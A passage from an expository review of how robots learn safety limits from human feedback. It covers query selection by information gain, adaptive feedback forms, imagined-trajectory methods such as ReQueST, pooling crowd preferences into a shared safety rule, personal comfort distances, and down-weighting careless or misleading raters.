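The same robot did worse with vague instructions. Given "be extra careful near stairs" or a warning that fruit can fall from trees, it succeeded in only six of ten runs. In the other four, it ran out of time without breaking the limit, either because it had marked too large an area as dangerous or because the filter kept overriding the planner. The formula for such instructions treats the robot as unsafe only if it is both near the object and moving too fast. A slow robot may therefore go right up to the stairs,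 which might alarm a parent who meant "keep well away".

Vague names cause similar trouble. When Santos and colleagues told the robot to avoid the "exercise station", it marked an area about four times as large as the real one, a false alarm. When they called it "floormat and weights", the marked area was 0.83 times the real size because the system ignored parts that were far from the robot. This was a partial missed danger, since at least 17% of the exercise area remained open to the robot.

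A robot may also pick the wrong object. If it is facing a speaker who asks for "the cup on the right" (an example from *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, 2026), the speaker's right is the robot's left. *CATWAY* (2026) tests robots on instructions that are ambiguous for similar reasons, such as several matching objects, a missing value with no safe default, or an unknown preference. The test includes a round in which the robot can ask for clarification, but the replies are simulated.

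When people give a robot a rule, they leave out exceptions that seem obvious to them. "Never touch me" would prevent a robot from steadying someone who is about to fall. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) therefore ties each ban to a condition, as in "never touch a person while holding a knife". This works only for conditions that somebody, or the language model, has thought of.

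In that system, the language model derives the rules from general safety principles, the objects in the room and the robot's skills, without access to the user's instruction. This prevents a careless instruction from weakening the rules, but it also prevents the system from adapting them to a user's particular needs. For example, a sensible general rule might keep hot drinks half a metre from everyone, which would put the coffee out of reach of a person who cannot extend their arm. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026), a model can also propose new rules during use. After a review, the system adds them to its permanent list and uses the approved feedback to train the model that proposed them. If the review misses a mistake, the model may learn to repeat it.

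Filling gaps is sometimes welcome. The occupational therapists in the paralysis study marked the language model down for lacking foresight, because it did not adjust settings based on a diagnosis before the person complained. A good guess could prevent a new user from being frightened. But two people with the same diagnosis may want different things, so the robot should treat the guess as provisional until the user confirms it.

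### Checking the rule with the speaker

The simplest safeguard is for the robot to read the rule back to the person before using it, for example, "I will stay 50 centimetres from your left hand, even when you reach for the cup." This shows the person a distance they never specified and an exception they forgot to mention.

There is some evidence that this is practical. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the language model interpreted the instruction correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight, so it never acted on a wrong interpretation. However, the 60 attempts covered only 12 instructions, each repeated five times. The participants with paralysis reviewed the rules derived from their words and reported that they understood what the robot would do, but nobody tested whether they would have noticed a wrong rule. Shankar and colleagues ran such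 a test on the second language model, which graded 360 deliberately damaged sets of rules with about 97% accuracy. The same test with people would show whether they catch mistakes when they review a rule or just approve it out of politeness.

A simulation can reveal problems that are hard to notice in a sentence. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* checks each proposed action against a reconstruction of the scene before the robot carries it out. This can prevent a collision with the table, but a collision check will not detect that the robot is pouring water into the wrong cup. A user who saw the simulated run first might notice the mistake. The driving study suggests that people can judge simulated clips, although both labellers skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the learned simulator had produced distorted images.

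The most useful clip would probably show the robot only just obeying the rule. If the limit is 50 centimetres, a simulated delivery that stops at 51 shows the person about how close the rule would let the robot come, while one that stops at a metre would look fine under almost any limit. None of these studies tried using such borderline clips.

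## Choosing what to ask and how to ask it

A clip of the robot stopping a centimetre outside the limit is a good way to check a rule that somebody has already stated. It is a poor way to discover the rule, because few people could say whether they would rather have the cup stop 49 or 51 centimetres from their hand. If a user will answer only 20 questions before losing patience, the robot should ask questions that would teach it a lot and that the user can answer reliably, though these two aims can conflict.

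### The value of an easy question

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows how an informative question can be too hard to answer. In its example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate. The right speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, so the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the user can't see the difference and has to guess.

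Volume removal, a popular way of choosing questions, tends to produce such pairs because it picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical trajectories scores at least as high on this measure as any other question. The method works in practice only because the search usually stops at another question first.

They propose choosing questions by expected information gain instead. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

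H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected gain from a question is

gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | preference) ]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which answer it will get. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew what the person wanted, because people don't always answer correctly. Asking someone to compare two identical trajectories has a gain of 1 − 1 = 0.

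Suppose the coffee robot considers every speed from 0 to 100 centimetres per second equally likely to be the user's ideal, and the user prefers whichever of two speeds is closer to it. The table compares three questions.

| Which speed do you prefer (cm per second)? | Gain if the answer is always correct | Share of correct answers | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 or 51 | 1.00 | 60% | 0.03 |
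| 10 or 30 | 0.72 | 95% | 0.49 |
| 20 or 80 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.71 |

If people answered perfectly, asking them to choose between 49 and 51 would be better than asking them to choose between 10 and 30, because the robot already expects most people to prefer 30 to 10. With realistic answers, the question about 49 and 51 is about 17 times worse. The best question, 20 or 80, divides the range at the same point as 49 or 51 but is easy to answer. One answer to it leaves the robot 95% sure which half of the range contains the ideal speed. The robot would need about 37 answers on average to become that sure by repeating the question about 49 and 51, even if the person's errors were independent.

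The calculation is only as accurate as the robot's estimate of how often people are right. Someone who overestimates how well the arm can brake will answer an easy question confidently but wrongly, and the calculation will still count that answer as information.

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the robot picks one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of possible questions and ignoring sampling error, this method gets at least 90% of the information in the best sequence by asking about 2.3 times as many questions. They also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example for the time it takes to answer. The robot stops asking when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question.

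In simulations, the robot learned faster when its questions were chosen by information gain than by volume removal, and people who taught a real Fetch robot said the information-gain questions were easier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also used information gain to choose questions, for a robot that learns from demonstrations as well as preferences. In user studies for *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), questions chosen by information gain led to better predictions of people's other answers than random questions did. Predictions also improved when people could mark on a scale how strongly they preferred one trajectory over another.

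A robot can also learn from experience which questions are too hard for people to answer. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets people say that two clips are too similar to compare. A neural network assigns each clip a position in an abstract space. Training moves clips apart if people could tell which was better, and together if they couldn't. The method then favours pairs at distances where people have usually given a clear answer.

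Mu and colleagues tested their method in nine simulated tasks, using a program in place of human labellers that declined to compare similar clips. They ran each task at two settings for how often the program declined, and their method scored higher than five others in 17 of the 18 comparisons. It also did better with human labellers, who found the clips in its pairs easier to tell apart.

A robot that avoids hard questions can't locate a safety limit exactly, because clips just on either side of the limit look similar. Easy questions might narrow the minimum distance from someone's hand to between 25 and 32 centimetres, and the user might be unable to tell apart clips within that range. The robot can then stop asking and keep 32 centimetres away. The few extra centimetres will rarely matter, and they require no effort from the user.

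### Choosing the form of the question

The methods above select what to ask about but not what kind of answer to request. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose both. A longer 2026 paper with the same title added studies with people.

Their method, adaptive feedback selection (AFS), assumes that the robot can already do its task and only needs to learn a penalty for unintended harm, such as knocking over a glass on the way to a bin. The penalty for each action in each state is 0 for no harm, 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. The robot subtracts the learned penalty from its reward, so AFS has no separate threshold.

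The robot learns in rounds. It first groups states with similar features, for instance those that contain a fragile obstacle. In every round it asks about at least one state from each group, but it asks more about groups where people's feedback has contradicted its predictions. It measures the contradiction by the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(l) ln( p(l) / q(l) )

where p(l) is the share of actions in a state that people's feedback assigns to harm level l, and q(l) is the share the robot predicted. Suppose the arm can move in four directions and the robot predicted 98% no harm, 1% mild and 1% severe. If the feedback shows that one of the four moves is severely harmful and the others are harmless, D is 0.60. If the prediction had been correct, D would be 0.

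The measure compares only the shares, so it can miss errors about which moves are harmful. If the robot predicts that moving left is severely harmful and moving right is harmless, and the truth is the reverse, the shares match and D is 0. The robot then has no reason to ask about that state again, although it is wrong about both moves. In the 2026 version, the robot can also stop asking entirely once D is low enough, so this error could end the questions too early.

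Next the robot chooses a form of feedback. The study with a real arm used four:

- approval, in which the person says whether one action is safe;
- ranking, in which the person picks the safer of two actions;
- correction, in which the person replaces an unsafe action with a safe one;
- demonstration, in which the person shows a safe action and the robot compares it with its own.

Every form of feedback except approval can produce wrong labels even when the person makes no mistake. In a ranking, the robot marks the chosen action as safe and the other as unsafe, which creates a false alarm if both were safe and a missed danger if both were dangerous. After a demonstration, the robot marks its own action as unsafe if it differs from the person's, even though there may be several safe ways to move past a glass. Using several forms of feedback makes the robot less dependent on the errors of any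 one.

The robot picks the form f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √( ln t / n(f) )

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person answers a request in that form, and C(f) is the effort it takes them. V(f) is the divergence that remained after the robot last learned from that form. The papers call V "information gain", but a small value is better, since it means that the robot's predictions now agree with the feedback. The second term favours forms that the robot has rarely used, where t is the number of the round and n(f) is how often the person has answered in that form. (A small constant added to n(f) prevents division by zero.)

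Suppose that in round 10 a user answers 90% of requests for approval, which take an effort of 1, and 60% of requests for a demonstration, which take an effort of 3. The remaining divergence is 0.2 for approval and 0.05 for demonstrations. The first term is then 4.5 for approval and 4.0 for demonstrations. But if the user has given eight approvals and only one demonstration, the totals are 5.0 for approval and 5.5 for demonstrations, so the robot asks for a demonstration. For someone who can't push the arm, ψ would be close to 0 for demonstrations and corrections, and the robot would mostly ask questions they can answer on a screen.

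### Thirty people and a robot arm

In three simulated tasks with simulated feedback, AFS incurred penalties similar to or lower than those of the alternatives. One task was to cross a city, where driving on grass was mildly harmful and driving through puddles on grass severely harmful. The simulated user made few mistakes, and AFS assumes that all feedback is immediate and accurate.

The researchers then recruited 30 members of the public aged 18 to 72, most of whom knew of similar robots but had never used one. A robot arm had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box to two bins without hitting the objects in between. Hitting a fragile object was severely harmful with the box, for example, but mildly harmful with the toy. Participants first practised each form of feedback and rated how much effort it took and how likely they would be to answer. They then taught the robot under four conditions.

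| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty | Workload (1 to 7) | Perceived competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFS | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Earlier method that chooses only the form | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| AFS with demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| AFS with randomly chosen states | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

The penalty roughly tripled when the robot asked about random states or always asked for a demonstration, which is good evidence that both choices matter. The advantage over the earlier method is much less certain, because the difference of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of AFS's average (1.21).

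The methods also differed in reliability, which the averages don't show. With the earlier method the standard error was 0.00, so practically every participant's robot incurred a penalty of 5, equivalent to one mild collision. Results with AFS varied widely, and its standard error of 1.21 across 30 people means that some robots must have had penalties above 10. A cautious buyer might prefer a robot that always has one mild collision to one that usually has none but occasionally does much worse.

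The evidence that AFS reduces effort is weak. Participants rated its workload lower than the earlier method's, but the only significant difference was between the earlier method and the version with random states. Among the forms of feedback, approval was significantly less demanding than demonstration (2.11 against 2.62), and no other pair differed significantly. Participants rated how well the robot's choice of states matched their own view of what was important at only 3.14 out of 7. They did not seem convinced that it was asking about the right states, even though those questions produced the best results.

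The workspace was a small grid of marked cells. The researchers acknowledge that choosing states and measuring divergence will be harder when an arm can move freely.

### Asking about what the robot has never seen

AFS directs questions to places where the robot has already been wrong. As it learns, a robot also keeps reaching places where nobody has judged its behaviour. Chirra and colleagues use novelty sampling to find these in RLSF, which learns a cost from safety labels.

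With entropy sampling, a common alternative, the robot asks about the trajectories for which the learned cost is least certain. A state with an estimated 0.5 probability of being safe has the maximum uncertainty of 1 bit. More labels don't always reduce this uncertainty. Suppose the gripper has stopped 30 centimetres from the user's hand 100 times, and the user has called this safe 50 times and unsafe 50 times. The robot's estimate of 0.5 is then correct, and another label will hardly change it.

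Suppose a toddler sits down under the table for the first time. No one has labelled this state, but the network may still estimate a 0.98 probability that it is safe, because the rest of the scene resembles earlier ones. The uncertainty is only 0.14 bits, so entropy sampling would not select the state for labelling. We cannot tell from a neural network's estimate alone whether similar examples support it. One remedy is to train several networks and ask about states where their estimates differ, but this multiplies the computation needed.

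Novelty sampling chooses which trajectories to show people by counting the novel states in each one. The robot multiplies each state by a table of random numbers and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives a short code that similar states tend to share. A state is novel if its code has never occurred in a labelled trajectory. After each round of training, the robot shows people every trajectory that contains at least a set number of novel states. Fewer trajectories reach that number as training goes on, so the number of questions falls without a planned schedule.

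Chirra and colleagues used simulated labels to compare novelty sampling with random and entropy sampling, each with either a constant or a decreasing number of queries per round. Novelty sampling did better than all the other methods, using about 1,950 queries on average against their budget of 2,000. Among the others, entropy sampling did better than random sampling, and a decreasing schedule did better than a constant one.

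The numbers of queries were almost equal, so the benefit came from which trajectories the robot asked about and when. The results are averages over only three training runs, and they don't show how much of the benefit came from the timing, because novelty sampling also determines when the robot asks.

The method could work less well with people. One label is enough to make a state familiar, so the robot won't seek out that state again to check whether the label was a mistake. If the code is too short, a gripper 15 centimetres from a hand may have the same code as one 25 centimetres away, so the robot will treat a dangerous distance as familiar. If the code is too long, a new tablecloth may trigger a round of questions.

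### Asking about danger without causing it

A more basic limitation of novelty sampling is that the robot must enter a new state before anyone can judge it. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not when a toddler is under the table. ReQueST, a method introduced in 2020, lets the robot ask about events that have never happened. Researchers tested it in simple two-dimensional environments with simulated feedback.

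In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of ReQueST with data from real people. In a first-person computer game, an agent had to eat three apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty paid crowd workers each explored the game for eight hours, with instructions to avoid the edge. A neural network learned from their runs to predict the next images from the current one and the player's actions, so it could act as a simulator and generate video of behaviour nobody had tried.

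One contractor then watched short imagined clips and drew a curve over each to rate how good each moment was, from −1 to 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and became negative near the edge. A second network learned to predict these values. After 500 curves, the system searched for imagined clips with especially high or low predicted values, and a contractor drew 200 more. This search can expose errors before the agent acts on them, such as high predicted values for a clip in which the agent heads for the edge.

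People spent 160 hours exploring and 10 hours giving feedback. The finished agent planned ahead in the learned simulator and ate two of the three apples on average. A standard learning program ate all three, but it fell off the platform more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring.

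Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the simulator had learned about danger from those falls by removing every run that contained one and repeating the process. The agent was about as safe as before because people had given low values to being near the edge, much as participants in the coffee study marked positions that were almost dangerous.

The form of the feedback also mattered. When contractors only labelled moments "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so there were few "good" moments to learn from. Even with the curves, the designers had to add a bonus for eating, because the agent would otherwise have stood beside an apple forever without eating it.

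Rahtz and colleagues say that people must be able to recognise danger for their approach to work, and that there should be a visible stage between safe and unsafe. There is no such stage when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, since the cup is safe until the gripper opens. They suggest learning from plastic cups instead, in the hope that the simulator will generalise. They left tests on real robots to future work.

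### Letting the user explore the simulator

Searching for informative clips is slow. Kazantzidis and colleagues, whose driving game the previous section described, found that each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compute. Their best version of ReQueST needed 75 clips, so the person spent about four hours waiting. Their own method didn't need the search, because its clips came from the person's five minutes of driving in the learned simulator.

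When both methods used the same kind of labels, the user's drives produced more varied clips and a car that covered more of the track, although the difference in performance was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). The change saved hours of waiting, but the time spent on the grass did not differ, so the change did not by itself make the car safer.

The car still drove fairly well when the simulator had recordings of only 25 drives instead of 600, but with 10 it could barely drive. It coped when either the road or the grass changed colour but drove much worse when both did, probably because it had learned to stay on grey and avoid green. A household robot that had learned to avoid a red rug might similarly fail to avoid a blue one.

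A user who drives in the simulator can demonstrate only the dangers they think of. ReQueST's search can also find behaviour that nobody would think to try, such as the Road Runner trick of dying to repeat a level. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a few minutes of driving followed by one or two rounds of search. This seems sensible, since the search would start from a better reward and the user would wait for far fewer clips.

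Researchers have since applied training on imagined behaviour to real robots. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses imagined trajectories to teach a robot task progress and safety, without risky exploration or a hand-written safety function. In physical tests, it had the best average results for completing tasks and for completing them safely.

### What people find easy

These methods need estimates of how much effort each kind of feedback takes, and a designer's guess may be wrong. *User Perception of Teachable Robots* (Tarakli and Di Nuovo, 2023) compared ratings of single actions with preferences between pairs of clips. Its 138 participants, aged 18 to 26 and recruited online, found the two equally easy to use. Both seemed slightly easier than a control condition in which the robot downloaded a program, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

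However, the participants never taught a robot. They watched videos of an experimenter who always gave correct feedback, so the study measured how easy teaching looks, not whether participants could choose correctly between two clips themselves. The averages and standard deviations for ease of use are also almost identical to those for how responsive the robot seemed, which suggests a copying error.

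Participants who were more outgoing had a better opinion of the robot when the experimenter rated its actions directly, perhaps because this looked more like a conversation. If that is right, the best form of feedback may depend on personality as well as physical ability.

In *Towards Engaging Teaching Interfaces for Mobile Robots* (Bhandari, Sero and colleagues, 2025), 20 people taught a mobile robot simple navigation tasks, using a design modelled on how people interact with dogs. Participants clearly preferred giving demonstrations to giving feedback. Those with more experience of technology gave more accurate demonstrations and found the system more intuitive.

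This is compatible with the robot-arm study, in which demonstrations were the most demanding form of feedback, because people can enjoy something that takes effort, and showing a small robot where to go is probably less work than guiding an arm past a vase. Designers should therefore measure the effort for their own robot and task, and shouldn't assume that the form of feedback people like best also gives the most accurate information.

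The effort may also change with practice. In *Enhancing Social Learning in Humanoid Robots Taught by Non-Expert Human Teachers*, 28 people who had never taught a robot guided the humanoid Pepper through cleaning tasks in five sessions. Most became significantly faster and more successful. The effort ratings in the robot-arm study came from a few minutes of practice, so a robot that relied on them for months would probably overestimate the effort and ask for too few demonstrations. It could ask for new ratings every few weeks, or estimate the effort from how long the person takes to answer.

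## Combining the feedback of many people

One person will answer only a limited number of questions, even if the robot chooses them well. A company with thousands of coffee robots could pool the answers of all its users, but the users will disagree. Some want the cup on their left and others on their right. Some feel safe when the gripper stops 20 centimetres from their hand, while others need 40. Some users will also press the wrong button, answer without watching, or lie.

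Averaging cancels out independent mistakes, as the example of the 1,000 raters showed. It doesn't resolve differences in goals, since the average of left and right is the middle of the keyboard. An average limit of 30 centimetres frightens the person who needs 40 and delays the person who would have accepted 20. A liar can also move the average as far as they like by giving an extreme enough answer.

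### One safety rule behind many goals

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown look for what users have in common despite their different goals. They assume that each person's reward has two parts:

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

Here z is the person's type, which the robot cannot observe. The personal part depends on the type, for example on where someone wants the cup. The shared part is −K for an unsafe action and 0 for any other, and it is the same for everyone. If a run has L steps, the condition

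K > 2L × (largest size of r_user)

ensures that everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Suppose a run has 50 steps and the personal reward for each step lies between −1 and 1. The worst safe run earns −50, and the best unsafe run earns 50 before the penalty. If K is above 100, a single unsafe step is enough to put the unsafe run behind.

A company could then train one reward model on everybody's comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data and no mistakes, this pooled model also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. Their proof uses an earlier result that such a model ranks runs by their Borda count. A run's Borda count is the share of users who prefer it to another run, averaged over all other runs. If everybody prefers one run to another, the preferred run must have the higher count.

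### How the majority's goals get in

The pooled model also learns what most people want. Suppose 80% of users want the cup on the left and 20% on the right, and all of them reject a delivery that swings across their arm. The model correctly ranks the swinging delivery last, but it also rates the left above the right by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, as though the majority's preference were a rule for everyone.

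This causes trouble when the robot gets a new task. Suppose the next user wants the cup on the right. The new reward is 1 for a delivery on the right, 0 for one on the left, and 2 for a swing across the arm, which also ends on the right but is quicker. To keep the robot safe, an engineer might combine the two rewards:

(1 − ω) × task reward + ω × pooled reward

If the pooled model rates the swing 4 lower than an ordinary delivery on the right, ω must be above 0.2 to prevent the swing and below 0.42 to prevent a delivery to the left. If 95% of the earlier users wanted the left, the upper limit falls to 0.25. If 99% did, it falls to 0.18, which is below the lower limit, so no value of ω produces a safe delivery on the right.

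Lin and Brown also prove that a large enough group can determine the whole ranking. Let T be the number of possible runs, and let N be the smallest number of runs that the group ranks between any two runs on which users disagree. If the group supplies more than (T − 1)/(N + T) of the data, the pooled model orders all runs exactly as that group does. In the cup example, T is 3 and N is 0, so 67% is enough. This threshold is higher than necessary here, since any majority would be enough.

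### Choosing among skills instead of adding rewards

The remedy restricts what the robot can do in a new task. It begins with a neural network, the encoder, that uses 16 comparisons by one person to summarise their type in four numbers. A second network learns a reward that depends on those numbers, and the two networks train together to predict the person's choices. The method doesn't need a list of the types that exist, but it does need a record of which answers came from the same person.

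Next the robot learns a policy that takes the four numbers as an extra input, so each type of user gets its own way of behaving, called a skill. One skill might deliver to the left and another to the right, but neither should swing across an arm, because no type likes that.

The new task comes with a reward that doesn't account for safety. At every step, a high-level policy picks a type, and the matching skill determines the movement. Training changes only the high-level policy, which receives the new reward minus a penalty for picking types that would be unusual in the crowd. For instance, the robot might put a cup in the middle by following the left-hand skill part of the way and then the right-hand one.

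If every skill is optimal for its type, any combination of them avoids unsafe actions. Real skills are imperfect, so Lin and Brown also limit the expected number of violations per run to

m × δ / K

where m is the number of times the robot picks a skill and δ is the most by which any skill falls short of the best possible total. With 50 picks, a shortfall of 2 and a K of 100, the limit is one violation per run. That is not very reassuring, but it is a worst case in which the whole shortfall comes from unsafe actions.

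### Six simulated environments

Lin and Brown tested the method on six simulated robots. Three were balls that had to reach a target, run between two boundaries or circle a point without entering forbidden areas. The others were jointed bodies that had to move in a given direction without exceeding a speed limit. Programs gave all the feedback, simulating two or four types of user in each environment.

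The table shows averages over the six environments. A reward of 1.00 matches the "oracle", a method with access to the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1.00 matches a robot that learned from the task reward alone. Safe-VPL trains its skills on the learned reward, while Safe-CPL trains them directly on the preferences.

| What the robot learned from | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |
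| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and pooled preferences, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward and preferences about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Skills, Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Both versions of the skill method removed at least 97% of the cost and kept over 90% of the oracle's reward. Nearly all of Safe-VPL's remaining cost came from the target-reaching task, where the dangerous areas moved from run to run. Its cost there was 0.17, compared with 0.04 for the oracle.

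A simpler method, which adds the simulated users' pooled answers to the task reward, did even better when those users judged only safety, because their answers contained no goals that could interfere with the new task. A company that can still choose its questions should therefore probably ask about safety separately. The skill method is more useful when people's answers already mix safety with their own goals.

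The researchers then let one type of user supply ten times as much data as each of the others. Across ten values of ω, the combined method's average reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93, and its average cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. The skill method's averages changed by at most 0.02. The combined method stayed safe when the pooled reward had most of the weight, but it did well only on tasks that resembled the majority's. It was unsafe on many tasks when the task reward had most of the weight.

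Random errors in the answers harmed safety more than task performance. As the researchers flipped more labels, the safety cost rose while the task reward hardly changed. The robot still learned a variety of skills, but some were no longer safe, which a company would miss if it counted only the cups delivered.

The experiments also fell well short of the condition on K. Lin and Brown set K to 10 because larger penalties kept the simulated robots from exploring. The clips lasted 16 or 64 steps, so even with personal rewards no larger than 1, the condition would require a K above 32 or 128, respectively. The proof therefore does not explain the encouraging results. Perhaps the method worked because unsafe clips tend to contain several unsafe steps.

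A crowd could supply the necessary feedback more easily than a household. Each environment used 160,000 or 320,000 comparisons, which would take about 350 to 700 hours at the roughly eight seconds per pair measured in the driving-game study. The company would also need more than one answer from each person, because safety got worse when the researchers kept the total constant but gave the encoder fewer comparisons per person. With only a few answers, the encoder may treat someone's choice of the less dangerous of two dangerous runs as a preference for dangerous runs.

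### People who accept some risk

The condition on K implies that no amount of saved time could make up for one unsafe moment, but people don't always behave that way. In the pilot study *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), ten people decided whether to guard against a robot's disturbance, whose probability varied. Five guarded against it every time. The other five did so more often as the disturbance became more likely, but typically less than 10% of the time when its probability was 10%. The study attributes this to the effort involved.

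Some researchers measure how people weigh speed against safety before training a system. For *PATH* (2026), a paper on driving a robot remotely over rough ground, 15 people answered five questions about their confidence and their preference for speed over safety. Their total scores could range from 5, for the most conservative driver, to 25, for the one most concerned with efficiency. They had practised for more than eight hours on average, so they were not novices.

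People can also agree on how bad an accident would be but perceive its probability differently. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, cite evidence that people give too much weight to rare bad outcomes. Suppose someone treats a 1% chance of a bump as if it were 4%. A robot that assumes they use the correct probability will conclude that they find a bump four times as bad as they do. Tung and colleagues simulated users with this kind of distortion in preliminary experiments on robots moving among people. A model that allowed for the distortion recovered much better rewards than one that did not. However, some people in the pilot study seemed to give a 10% risk too little weight, so a single correction is unlikely to suit everyone.

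Hurried users are a particular problem for the skill method because the robot can end up taking the risks they accept with everyone else. Suppose one type of user likes the robot to reach past their hand because it saves three seconds. The encoder may correctly identify this type, and the robot will learn a skill that reaches past hands. If a new task then rewards speed, the high-level policy is rewarded for picking that skill, even when a different person is at the table.

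Lin and Brown reach a similar conclusion for users who share a cost but have different thresholds. If three people accept totals of 1, 5 and 20 seconds near their hand, the only limit they have in common is 20. The robot can exceed even that limit when it switches between skills. Suppose one skill spends 20 seconds near the hand in the first half of a delivery and another spends 20 seconds there in the second half. Each skill stays within the limit, but a robot that switches from the first to the second halfway through spends 40 seconds there. Keeping to one skill for longer reduces this risk but makes the robot less flexible in new tasks.

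A rule shared by all users is most plausible for severe harm. Almost everyone would reject a delivery that scalds somebody, however much time it saved. A crowd can teach a robot not to pour coffee on people, but its members may not agree on how close to them the robot can carry the cup.

### Personal limits

A robot can use the spread of people's answers, instead of their average, to set a distance for people it has never met. Suppose five people stop an approaching robot at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 140 centimetres. The average is 88, which is too close for two of them. A limit of 90 suits four of the five.

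In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) set limits in this way with data from 41 people recruited from a university community, two thirds of whom had never interacted with a physical robot. A humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked towards each seated participant at 0.4 metres per second, and the participant clicked a mouse to stop it at the edge of what felt comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four positions. People stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres further away when its arms were fully extended than when they were down. The distance large enough to be comfortable for 80% of people ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 metres, depending on arm position.

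The robot may therefore be able to come closer by changing its posture, without causing more discomfort. In a calculation by Gao and colleagues, a robot with its arms extended could not approach to 1.10 metres without exceeding a 20% chance that the person would stop it, but it could if it paused further away and changed the position of its arms. They did not test this plan on people. They also insist that such limits describe when people intervene, and that physical safety needs a separate hard limit based on factors such as braking and sensor errors. Because one person in five would still want more room, the limit derived from many people's feedback is only a starting point.

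Other preferences differ even more from person to person. In *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (2026), Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues had 20 people explore how they wanted a robot arm to do household tasks such as loading a dishwasher, after a smaller study with ten. Preferences differed between users and between tasks, though people tended to want motion smoother than their own demonstrations. The study concerned the style of the motion, and people might agree more about danger. But it is a reason to doubt that a limit learned from a crowd will suit a particular person, or that one learned from one task will suit another.

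A robot can move gradually from the crowd's limit to the user's own. If μ is the crowd's average and x is the average of n answers from the user, a standard estimate is

(n × x + k × μ) / (n + k)

where k is the variance of one person's repeated answers divided by the variance between people. Suppose the crowd's average is 30 centimetres, people differ from one another by about 8, and one person's answers vary by about 12. Then k is 144/64, or 2.25. If a new user's answers average 45 centimetres, the estimate is 35 after one answer and 42 after nine. The user would feel the robot come too close throughout that time, so it makes sense to start from a cautious distance and let the user bring the robot nearer. How much this would improve on pooled data is unclear. The coffee study that compared personal and pooled barriers found no significant difference.

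### Careless raters

Some raters barely look at the clips. If each rater's accuracy is known, the robot can give their answers different weights. When errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability q is ln(q / (1 − q)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One rater with 90% accuracy therefore narrowly outvotes five with 60% accuracy who all disagree with them.

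The robot can estimate these probabilities from how often people agree. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to a 1979 method that guesses the correct labels, uses them to estimate each person's error rate, and then uses those rates to improve the guess. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) applies a related method to preferences between trajectories. This method can also reveal a small group of users working together to steer the result.

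All of these methods treat agreement among raters as evidence of accuracy. If most raters share a false belief about the robot arm's brakes, the methods will treat a rater who knows better as careless.

### Raters who mislead on purpose

Someone who always gives the wrong answer is more informative than someone who answers at random, provided that the robot detects the pattern. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a trust value α, which replaces β in the Bradley-Terry model. As with β, a value of 0 means that the answers are random. But α can also be negative, which means that the rater tends to prefer the worse run, and the model then reverses their answers. The robot learns the reward and the trust values together, even if the raters judged different pairs.

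The model uses only the product of a rater's trust value, α, and the difference in reward between two runs, so the probabilities stay the same if every reward and every trust value changes sign. It is therefore impossible to tell from the answers alone whether three raters are honest and one is lying or the reverse. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in everyone and no assumption about the reward, so that the larger group determines the direction of the reward. In 200 simulated trials with three reliable raters and one who misled the robot, the method found the right direction every time. With one reliable rater and three who misled the robot, it was wrong every time.

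The researchers then trained simulated robots on four tasks, using programs as raters. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one in four raters gave misleading feedback. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. An ordinary method that gave all raters equal weight almost never succeeded. A rater that was misleading only some of the time got a trust value near zero, so its feedback had little effect on the robot.

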